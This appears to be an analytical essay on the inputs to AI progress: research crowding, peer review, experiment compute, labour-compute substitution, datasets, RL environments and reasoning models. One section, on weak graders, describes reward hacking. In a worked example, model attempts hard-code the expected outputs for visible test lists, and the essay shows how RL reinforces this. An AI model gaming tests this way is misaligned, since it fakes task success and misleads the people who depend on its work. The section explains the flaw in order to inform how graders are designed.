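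Merton's figures allow a rough estimate of how often researchers duplicate each other's discoveries. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price noted that the pattern of multiples resembles pure chance. If successes fall at random on the discoveries within reach, with an average of μ per discovery, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets should be μ/3. Merton counted 51 triplets and 179 doublets, which gives a μ of about 0.85. At that level of effort, 21 per cent of the discoveries within reach have two or more discoverers, 36 per cent have one, and 43 per cent have none.

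Doubling the effort raises the share of available discoveries that somebody makes from 57 to 82 per cent. That is 1.4 times as many discoveries, equivalent to a λ of about 0.5 in the production function. The estimate is crude because Merton's cases are not a random sample, and a growing field also brings new discoveries within reach. But the calculation shows that multiple discoveries can be frequent even when many opportunities are missed. Frequent multiples are good evidence that ideas seldom depend on one irreplaceable person, but much weaker evidence that an idea will arrive as soon as conditions allow.

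### Crowding into one approach

Duplication increases when researchers choose similar projects. Lu and colleagues tested whether they have done so, using 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, 73,089 peer reviews, and the publishing histories of 3.7 million authors.

To measure diversity, they picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, favouring words that are frequent in that abstract and rare in others. For each year they counted how many papers had each word among their top ten, and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts. With n words and counts x₁ to xₙ in ascending order, this is

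G = 2 Σ(i × xᵢ) / (n Σxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

If four words each appear five times, G is 0. If three appear once and the fourth appears 17 times, G is 0.6.

The coefficient stayed roughly flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Citation inequality also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. The 2017 break remains when Lu and colleagues use five or fifteen words per abstract. It is also unlikely to be a side effect of having more papers, because the field had already grown for decades without such a change.

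Researchers moved towards AI over the same period. Lu and colleagues labelled each author by their main subfield in each year (AI, systems or theory) and found 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81 per cent ended in AI. The other 46 per cent include moves out of AI, so the net gain could be as small as 70,000 moves over 36 years. The probability of moving peaks 31.8 years after first publication, which is late in most careers, although Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career.

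They also tracked the birth and death of ideas, treating every noun as an idea. A noun counts as established in a year if at least ten papers use it both in that year and in the next. It dies after three years below that level, but can revive. The share of new nouns jumped and then fell after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017. They fitted the number of living nouns in each period to a curve that rises in an S-shape and then declines, and found that the number fell modestly below the curve's ceiling after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after advances in electron microscopy and after the protein-structure model AlphaFold.

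Their explanation is that a bigger breakthrough draws more of the field's attention, which uses up the variety of ideas researchers would have drawn on for the next one. If this is right, growth in the field could make the next breakthrough less likely. It would also undermine a basic assumption of the production function, that only the number of researchers matters and not how they are spread across topics.

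The rise in concentration is convincing, but the claimed exhaustion of ideas is not. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, objects that nouns are not the same as concepts, since researchers can describe new methods in familiar words. For example, "attention" was already a common term when the transformer was introduced. The fitted curve also has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains only six yearly counts, so the curve could match almost any history. Lu and colleagues themselves say that the years since 2022 are too few for a definite conclusion about language models.

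The Gini result covers all of computer science, and AI's share of the papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent as concentration increased. The coefficient could therefore have risen even if AI research did not narrow. The noun counts suggest, if anything, that AI did better than other subfields, with more new nouns appearing and fewer old ones disappearing after each breakthrough. The losses were in other subfields, which could still hurt AI later, since useful ideas may come from outside it.

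The study doesn't measure how well AI models perform, so it can't show that models are improving more slowly, that transformers have reached a limit, or that concentration delayed any particular advance. The years of narrowing include the whole rise of large language models and the first reasoning models. Either variety of vocabulary matters little for such progress, or its loss takes more than eight years to have an effect.

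### Review that cannot keep up

Experts also have to read new ideas, and the time they have for this is not keeping pace with the number of papers. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals and recruited 353. The 2025 programme chairs said they could not give authors an extra chance to answer late objections, because doing so fairly would have added weeks to a fixed timetable.

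Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Some of that fall may come from the sample, which includes only ICLR before 2021 and dozens of other venues later. They also say that acceptance "increasingly resembles a coin flip", but the best experiment on the question found about as much chance in NeurIPS reviewing in 2021 as a similar experiment had found in 2014, when the conference was far smaller. In the 2021 experiment, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of those papers, which implies that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again.

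Conferences have responded by asking people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this policy with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the rest. As the link between submitting and reviewing grew stronger, accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. The result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions, including that reviewers penalise a paper's distance from their own taste 7.5 times as heavily as its distance from the author's expertise. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

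Poor peer review probably does less damage in AI than in most sciences, because researchers usually post papers online before a conference has judged them. In 2024, ICLR rejected the paper on Mamba, a prominent alternative to the transformer, but other researchers kept using and extending the design. Poor review may do more harm to papers by unknown authors, which few people will read among thousands of others unless a conference selects them.

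### Large fields and disruptive papers

Johan Chu and James Evans had already argued in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that too many papers can hold a field back. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers rarely climbed it gradually. Evans also co-wrote the 2026 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

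Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers turn to well-known work, while new ideas compete so fiercely that few get sustained attention. AI now publishes well over 100,000 papers a year, so by their account its best-known papers should be hard to displace. But Lu and colleagues found that the shares of citations going to the original AlexNet and transformer papers each peaked and then declined. Citations measure what researchers read and credit, so a stable list of most-cited papers is only indirect evidence that ideas have slowed.

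Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, tried to measure the ideas more directly. Their CD index rests on the assumption that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. For each paper they looked at the following five years and computed

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

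Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means the paper is fully disruptive, and −1 means it is fully consolidating. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by 92 to 100 per cent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total grew enormously. Taken at face value, these findings would weaken the third premise.

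Critics have found two serious problems with the measure. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that some papers have no references recorded in the database. No later paper can be counted as citing those missing references, so B and R are zero and any later citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Holst and colleagues attributed most of the decline to these gaps, which are more common for older papers. The error especially affects the count of highly disruptive papers, because the faulty records all get top scores.

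*The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) showed that longer reference lists alone lower the index. When authors cite more papers, they are more likely to include one of a given paper's predecessors, which raises B and R even if that paper is just as original.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied to Holst's group in 2025 that a significant decline remains after removing the papers with no recorded references. They may be right that there is a decline, but its size is now in doubt. Their data also stop in 2010, two years before AlexNet, so they can support a general worry about large fields but are not direct evidence about modern AI.

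## Compute for experiments

Researchers can rarely tell by argument alone whether an idea about AI works. They have to train one model with the idea and another without it, then compare them. Researchers who can't get the chips for this may have many ideas but no way to tell which are good.

### One idea from proposal to full training run

Suppose a researcher proposes a change to the attention layer that should let a model learn more from the same text. A standard approximation, which Kaplan and colleagues also used, gives the cost of testing it:

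C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The table shows a plausible sequence of tests. It assumes the smaller models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the lab rents NVIDIA H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40 per cent of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

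| Step | What the lab trains | FLOP | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | One model with 100 million parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | $2 |
| Scaling test | Four sizes up to 3 billion parameters, with and without the change | 2.4 × 10²¹ | $3,400 |
| Near-frontier test | Two models at 1% of the full run, with and without the change | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2.8 million |
| Full run | The new frontier model | 10²⁶ | $140 million |

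Before an experiment is run, someone has to decide that the idea is worth testing. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, that decision depends on cost, benefit and whether the answer would help make Anthropic's model Claude smarter. A good idea can go untested because nobody with access to chips expects much from it. With more compute, a lab can test ideas that seem less likely to work.

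The small test is cheap but easy to misread. Two runs of the same design end with slightly different losses, because each starts from different random numbers. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the change lowers the loss by 0.005, a single run of each version can't distinguish the gain from luck. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

0.005 × √(2/n)

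With eight runs each, the error is half the size of the gain, which is usually good enough. Extra compute also lets researchers do more tuning. A new design often needs different training settings from the old one, so a good idea can look bad with the wrong settings. Tuning only the new design can also make a poor idea seem like an improvement.

A scaling test shows whether the gain lasts as models grow. Suppose the new design starts with a 2 per cent lower loss, but its loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.048) while the old design's falls in proportion to C^(−0.050). The lead shrinks to 1.1 per cent when compute has grown 100-fold and disappears at about 24,000-fold. The full run in the table uses about 80 million times the compute of the small test. Some ideas help only large models, so researchers who relied on a small test would wrongly discard them.

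Near the frontier, a change has to work with everything else in the design. Two changes that each help on their own may fix the same weakness, so the second adds nothing. A design may also become unstable in a long run, or need fewer operations but run slower on real chips. The full training run that follows is mainly meant to produce a product, and hardly any company would pay for it twice to learn what one change contributed. A failure at this stage is therefore expensive and hard to diagnose.

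### How much compute labs have and where it goes

Training compute has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2018 for frontier models, and about fivefold a year for the leading language models.

More recent figures cover all of a lab's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose during 2025 from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s to 1.74 million, with a plausible range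 of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure.

Growth on this scale may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI has guessed that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time needed for the next one. A lab's largest training runs could still grow fivefold a year for a while by taking a larger share of its compute, but that would leave a smaller share for experiments. If the lab's total compute tripled each year while its largest run grew fivefold, the run's share would rise by two thirds every year. A lab can also gain compute by outbidding other users of chips. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

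Research and training take most of the compute at the labs for which spending figures are available. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $2 billion on inference (running finished models for users). The other rows of the table come from an Epoch AI breakdown based on company filings for the two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, and second-hand reports for Anthropic.

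| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research does not seem to have fallen as its sales grew. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that it estimated less than a third of this was spent on serving customers.

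"Research and training" includes both experiments and the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that most of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in this category in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models. That makes sense if many ideas fail, and it means that developing a famous model costs far more than its final training run.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) divides the company's research compute differently. Safety work took about 6 per cent of that compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These shares cover a single week, so one large training run could change them a lot, and they don't separate experiments from final training. *Pacing AI via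 Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the type and chip-hours of every job, which would make a proper breakdown possible.

Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff in 2025, less than it spent on research compute. Douglas and Verstyuk's income-share reasoning would then give compute an exponent of about 0.59 in the production function, compared with their 0.2. This estimate is rough because the staff spending includes sales staff as well as researchers, and the compute spending includes final training runs as well as experiments.

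### What past innovations cost to develop

The compute used to train a frontier model is a poor guide to the compute needed to invent its parts. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) directly measured the compute used to invent them. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, listed 36 innovations in the pretraining of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models they built on. He included an innovation if developers had used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used, even if it had few citations elsewhere.

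For each innovation Barnett went back to the original paper, estimated the compute for every model its authors had trained, including the variants they trained for comparison, and added these up. He separately recorded the speed of the hardware they had used. Some examples:

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
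| Transformer, 2017 | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps a network's internal values in range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Spreads training memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 could repeat all the training in the transformer paper in about 28 hours. ZeRO shows why Barnett kept two measures. It changes how chips share the work without changing the mathematical result, so nobody had to train a whole model to test it, but the tests still took a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP.

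Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. About half would have been possible with no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about the same share with no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

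Losing half of all innovations would still be a large loss, and the count treats all 36 as equally valuable. If the half that needed the most compute produced most of the efficiency gains, the same caps would have done much more damage. The published experiments also leave out failures. If researchers used as much compute on each of 20 failed ideas as on one that worked, a success would have taken 21 times the recorded compute. Barnett acknowledges this, but points out that his figures are not the minimum compute needed, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

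Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the total compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s deliver about 10²³ FLOP a year at the speed assumed here, enough for 160 projects the size of FlashAttention but only a tenth of the median project in 2028. A compute cap that would have affected the field little in 2022 could therefore become severe. Part of the growth probably reflects the hardware available more than the compute needed, since researchers with more hardware ran larger experiments.

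These figures are some evidence that the compute needed for useful experiments can grow more slowly than the compute used to train the largest models. Compute per published innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew four- or fivefold. But Barnett counted the paper that introduced each idea and generally left out later tests in larger models, which are the experiments most likely to run short of compute. The study also covers only pretraining work that open developers disclosed.

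### Can people make up for scarce compute?

If experiment compute stopped growing, a lab could still hire more researchers or run more AI agents to think harder about each experiment. How much this would help depends on how easily research labor can substitute for compute, which is σ in the production function. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

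They inferred σ from how labs changed their mix of inputs as relative prices changed. With K for research compute, L for labour, w for the wage and p for the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs chooses

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is high if labs shift heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about 2.6 when they used total research compute, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their second version divides research compute by the size of a frontier training run, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. That version's estimate was about zero, so extra labour would add almost nothing without more compute.

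A simplified example shows how one history can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by giving each researcher 100 times as much of it. Then σ is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. Now suppose frontier training runs also use 100 times as much compute. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much relative to a salary, but each researcher can run only as many as before, so σ for experiments and researchers is 0.

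The choice between these estimates therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to show what will work at the frontier, which spending data can't tell us. If small experiments are reliable, total compute is the right measure, and a clever team can learn more from a fixed supply. But if researchers have to test every important idea near full scale, a million extra researchers would mostly wait for compute.

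I think the way labs work is probably between these extremes, where the method has problems.

If useful experiments in the example had grown only tenfold in size, the price of one relative to a salary would not have changed, yet labs would have bought ten times as many per researcher. Something other than price must have driven those purchases, such as better uses for compute or a shortage of good people to hire, and the formula would give no sensible value for σ. Because the study has data from only four labs, it helps identify the disagreement but does little to settle it.

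According to Todd, reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with bigger models. A researcher who tried it on a small model in 2020 might reasonably have given up on a sound idea.

People who doubt that compute is a hard limit argue that researchers can design experiments that need less of it. Barnett expects that scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier. Some innovations also reduce the computing time that later experiments need, as FlashAttention did for anything that uses attention.

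Suppose a lab has 1,000 chip-days and 100 ideas, of which five are good, and a conclusive test takes 100 chip-days. If the lab tests ten ideas chosen at random, it finds 0.5 good ideas on average. It could instead spend one chip-day screening each of the 100 ideas, then run conclusive tests on the nine that score best. If three of the five good ideas are among those nine, the lab finds six times as many with the same compute. If the screening results are uninformative, it finds slightly fewer, 0.45 on average.

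Choosing experiments better can have a similar effect without any screening runs. A team that picks ideas twice as likely to work gets as much from its chips as an average team with twice the compute. If one idea in 20 works, perfect judgement would raise the yield of each test at most 20-fold. Compute would still be the limit after that.

Extrapolation from small runs has the best evidence behind it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. But OpenAI had already settled on the training recipe, and loss changes more smoothly with compute than most measures of what a model can do. A new idea needs its own series of runs, and the more it differs from existing methods, the less reason there is to trust curves fitted to those methods.

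These replies make a σ of zero hard to believe, but they don't show that labour can replace compute without limit. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides credit between AI and compute, and its result depends on how well labour can replace compute. It takes a middle position, giving labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress when compute is fixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are helping the company's researchers run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to rise less than counts of experiments because research has other bottlenecks.

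### What a slowdown in compute would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would follow if compute were the only input to ideas. They measured AI progress by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

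In their model, time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows the production function with experiment compute as the whole research input, so in the long run it grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If labs keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, and a 1 per cent rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, then

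growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Compute growth therefore lengthens the time horizon in two ways, through larger training runs and through better methods. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This estimate doesn't require separate values for γ and r, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth reflects both.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after they corrected for some models having an inefficient balance of size and data. They don't treat the result as decisive, because the curve flattened a little at the top and they tested only two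 families. The comparison also tests only the link from compute to capability, so it can't show that compute alone produces new methods.

For future compute they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth continues at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. After 2030 they assumed growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. In this scenario AI completes one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. It reaches 80 per cent reliability on these tasks seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

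A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth dropped to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2031, two years late, and one due in 2031 would arrive in 2037, six years late.

The result depends heavily on leaving out labour, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. An appendix adds labour in Cobb-Douglas form. If r is 1, labour and experiment compute have equal exponents, and labour keeps growing at compute's earlier rate, then halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 37.5 per cent instead of 50. If labour growth also tripled, horizon growth would be slightly faster than before the slowdown. Few people expected human staff to grow that fast, but AI labour might.

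The forecast predates the acceleration measured in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Before publication, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

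This makes the compute model's assumption of no labour input harder to defend as a basis for dates in the 2030s. It doesn't refute the model, since Anthropic's compute was also growing very fast and the projected slowdown was not due until about 2028. The model also leaves out ideas that raise capability with little extra compute. A few of these on the scale of RL for reasoning could bring its milestones forward even if chip supplies grew as slowly as OpenAI projected.

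## New datasets and training environments

More chips let researchers test more ideas, but a model can learn only from the data and practice tasks that developers give it. Some people think breakthroughs consist mostly of new data. AI researcher Jack Morris defended this view in a 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*.

### Four breakthroughs and their data

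Morris counts four breakthroughs on the way to today's language models: deep neural networks, transformers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reasoning models. He says the mechanisms behind all four arguably existed by the 1990s. Each breakthrough came when developers began to use a new source of data at scale: ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), web text, people's judgements of a model's answers, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. He concludes that the next breakthrough will come from another new source of data, perhaps video or robots, and not from better reinforcement learning or a new kind of network.

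If data were nearly all that mattered, a breakthrough should follow soon after the data it needs becomes available, and its method should achieve little without that data.

| Breakthrough | Did the data exist before the method took off? | Did the method work without it? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes, ImageNet appeared in 2009 | Yes, on smaller tasks such as reading digits |
| Transformer, 2017 | Yes, web text had existed for years | Yes, on translation |
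| RLHF, 2022 | No, developers had to collect the judgements | No, the judgements are part of the method |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Yes, automatic checkers had existed for decades | No, RL needs some way to score answers |

ImageNet fits the argument fairly well. Neural networks like AlexNet dated from the 1980s, and a network with 60 million parameters needed a very large set of images to learn from. But other methods won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, with the same kind of data. AlexNet also required fast GPUs and several techniques for training deep networks. Morris suggests that another design would have handled ImageNet if AlexNet had not existed. This is plausible, but that design would probably have needed fast GPUs too.

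The transformer fits this pattern worst, because its inventors tested it on ordinary translation data and OpenAI trained the first GPT on books. Morris thinks that without transformers the field might have settled for LSTMs, but Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text in 2020 and the LSTMs learned less from it. He has better evidence from state-space models, another alternative to the transformer. Researchers spent about a year adjusting one in hundreds of ways until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that each dataset limits how much any model can learn from it. Such a limit must exist, but two designs can perform equally well without either being near it.

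With RLHF, the data is hard to separate from the idea. People compare several answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Nobody could have found this data on the web, because the answers did not exist until the model wrote them. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) notes that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result measures people's preferences on one set of prompts, so it doesn't show that the smaller model knew more.

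In three of the four cases, the data or the checkers existed for years before anyone could fully use them. Morris partly allows for this by including data that developers haven't "properly harnessed yet", but learning how to harness a source may take a conceptual breakthrough. His argument is more useful for guessing where the next breakthrough might come from than when. YouTube, for example, already had an enormous supply of video when he wrote, with about 500 hours uploaded every minute by his figure.

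### How an RL environment works

Unlike the other three sources, automatic checkers don't contain examples for a model to copy, so a developer has to build an environment in which the model produces its own attempts.

Suppose the task is to repair a function that calculates the median of a list of numbers. The function works for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns one of the two middle numbers instead of their average. The environment contains a private copy of the program, and the model can read files, edit files or run commands. It might read the function, run it on a short list, notice the wrong answer, change two lines and report that it has finished. The grader then runs ten tests that the model has not seen. The reward is 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise.

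The training program has the model attempt the task several times, because it learns from the differences between attempts. In a simple version of the update, each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the group:

advantage = reward − average reward

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The training program adjusts the parameters to make every choice in the successful attempts more likely and every choice in the failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It repeats this over a great many tasks. Some of the reinforced choices are useless, such as reading an irrelevant file, but over many attempts the useful ones appear in successes more often.

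If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only for models that succeed on some attempts but not all, so developers need harder tasks as models improve.

As Todd pointed out, RL for reasoning had to wait for better base models, because weaker ones produced too few correct solutions to learn from. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, only about one attempt in 27,000 succeeds. At 80 per cent, about one in 87 succeeds, so a few hundred attempts give the model enough to learn from. At 95 per cent, more than a third succeed.

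### What a weak grader teaches

A training run may need millions of scores, so the grader has to be fast and cheap as well as hard to fool. Compilers, test suites and exact answers to mathematical problems come close to meeting these requirements. Human judges are slow and expensive, and a model trained to predict their preferences can reproduce their mistakes.

In the median example, suppose the developer leaves the tests where the model can read them. Two attempts repair the function, three add code that recognises the test lists and returns the expected answers, and the remaining three fail. All five attempts that pass get a reward of 1, so the average is 0.625 and each of the five has an advantage of 0.375. The update reinforces each of the five equally, so cheating gets more reinforcement in total than honest repair because more of the attempts cheated. If the tests were hidden and used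 new lists, the three cheating attempts would get 0 and training would discourage them.

The problem is worse on tasks the model can't yet solve. If no honest attempt succeeds, only cheating has a positive advantage. So a developer who makes tasks harder without improving the graders may teach the model more about cheating than about solving the tasks.

A grader can also be too strict. If a test requires an error message with specific wording that the task description doesn't include, correct repairs score 0 and the model learns to avoid them. Both faults are easy to miss because the average reward can rise while the model gets worse at the real task.

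RL is harder to apply to tasks for which nobody can write a reliable grader. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on several measures since 2024, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. General Reasoning, a company founded by Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, tried to build an open-ended task with a numerical score. Its KellyBench requires an agent to build models for betting on a season of English football, starting with a simulated £100,000. Every frontier model tested lost money on average. Taylor and Taylor blame the industry's emphasis on coding and other procedural tasks, where few solutions are acceptable and a model doesn't have to search for a strategy.

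### Where reasoning models came from

By 2022 several groups had found that language models answered better if they wrote out intermediate steps. Some groups asked for the steps in the prompt. Meta's science model Galactica, which Ross Taylor helped to build, used special markers to set off a space where it could write out its working before answering.

Taylor then asked whether RL could improve the thinking itself. His team at Meta took Llama 2, trained it further on mathematics and science, and used RL on problems whose answers a program could check. They also trained a second model to estimate how promising a partial solution was. Taylor describes the results as the best in mathematics and reasoning inside Meta. But unlike later reasoning models, the model didn't get better when it had more time to think, and it didn't learn to notice a mistake and go back.

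Taylor and Taylor attribute the difference to better base models, more compute for RL and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once). Llama 2 had been trained on little good mathematics and could handle only about 4,000 tokens, which left it little room to revise its reasoning. Their account is a recollection of unpublished work, and nobody varied the three factors separately. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new data source was what had been missing, because the team had checkable answers and very nearly the right method and still did not get a reasoning model.

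OpenAI released the first public reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a simple method could work by training R1-Zero with RL on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. It also learned to write longer solutions and reconsider its steps, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either behaviour.

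The RL algorithms descend from work in the early 1990s, and the practice of writing out steps was already a few years old. The new idea was to combine them by letting a model think at length and training all of that thinking with a check on the final answer. More than one group had this idea before it worked well. The rest of the progress came from scale, through stronger base models, longer contexts and far more RL. According to OpenAI, o3 used roughly ten times as much training compute and thinking time as o1, and performance kept rising with compute much as it had in pretraining. So the step from o1 to o3 looks like scaling, while the step to o1 needed both a new idea and enough compute to make it work.

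### The same pretraining loss, different capabilities

The clearest measurement of what this training added appeared in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5 and argued that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), pointing out that the loss does not depend on the RL stage.

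*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
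| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 0.903 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40.5 per cent, compared with about 41.6 per cent for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o and o3 were therefore almost equally good at predicting text before their later training, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. The gap is 19 points on Epoch AI's public index, where GPT-4o scores 128 (Epoch AI, *GPT-4o (May 2024)*) and o3 scores about 147, with a 90 per cent range of 145 to 149.

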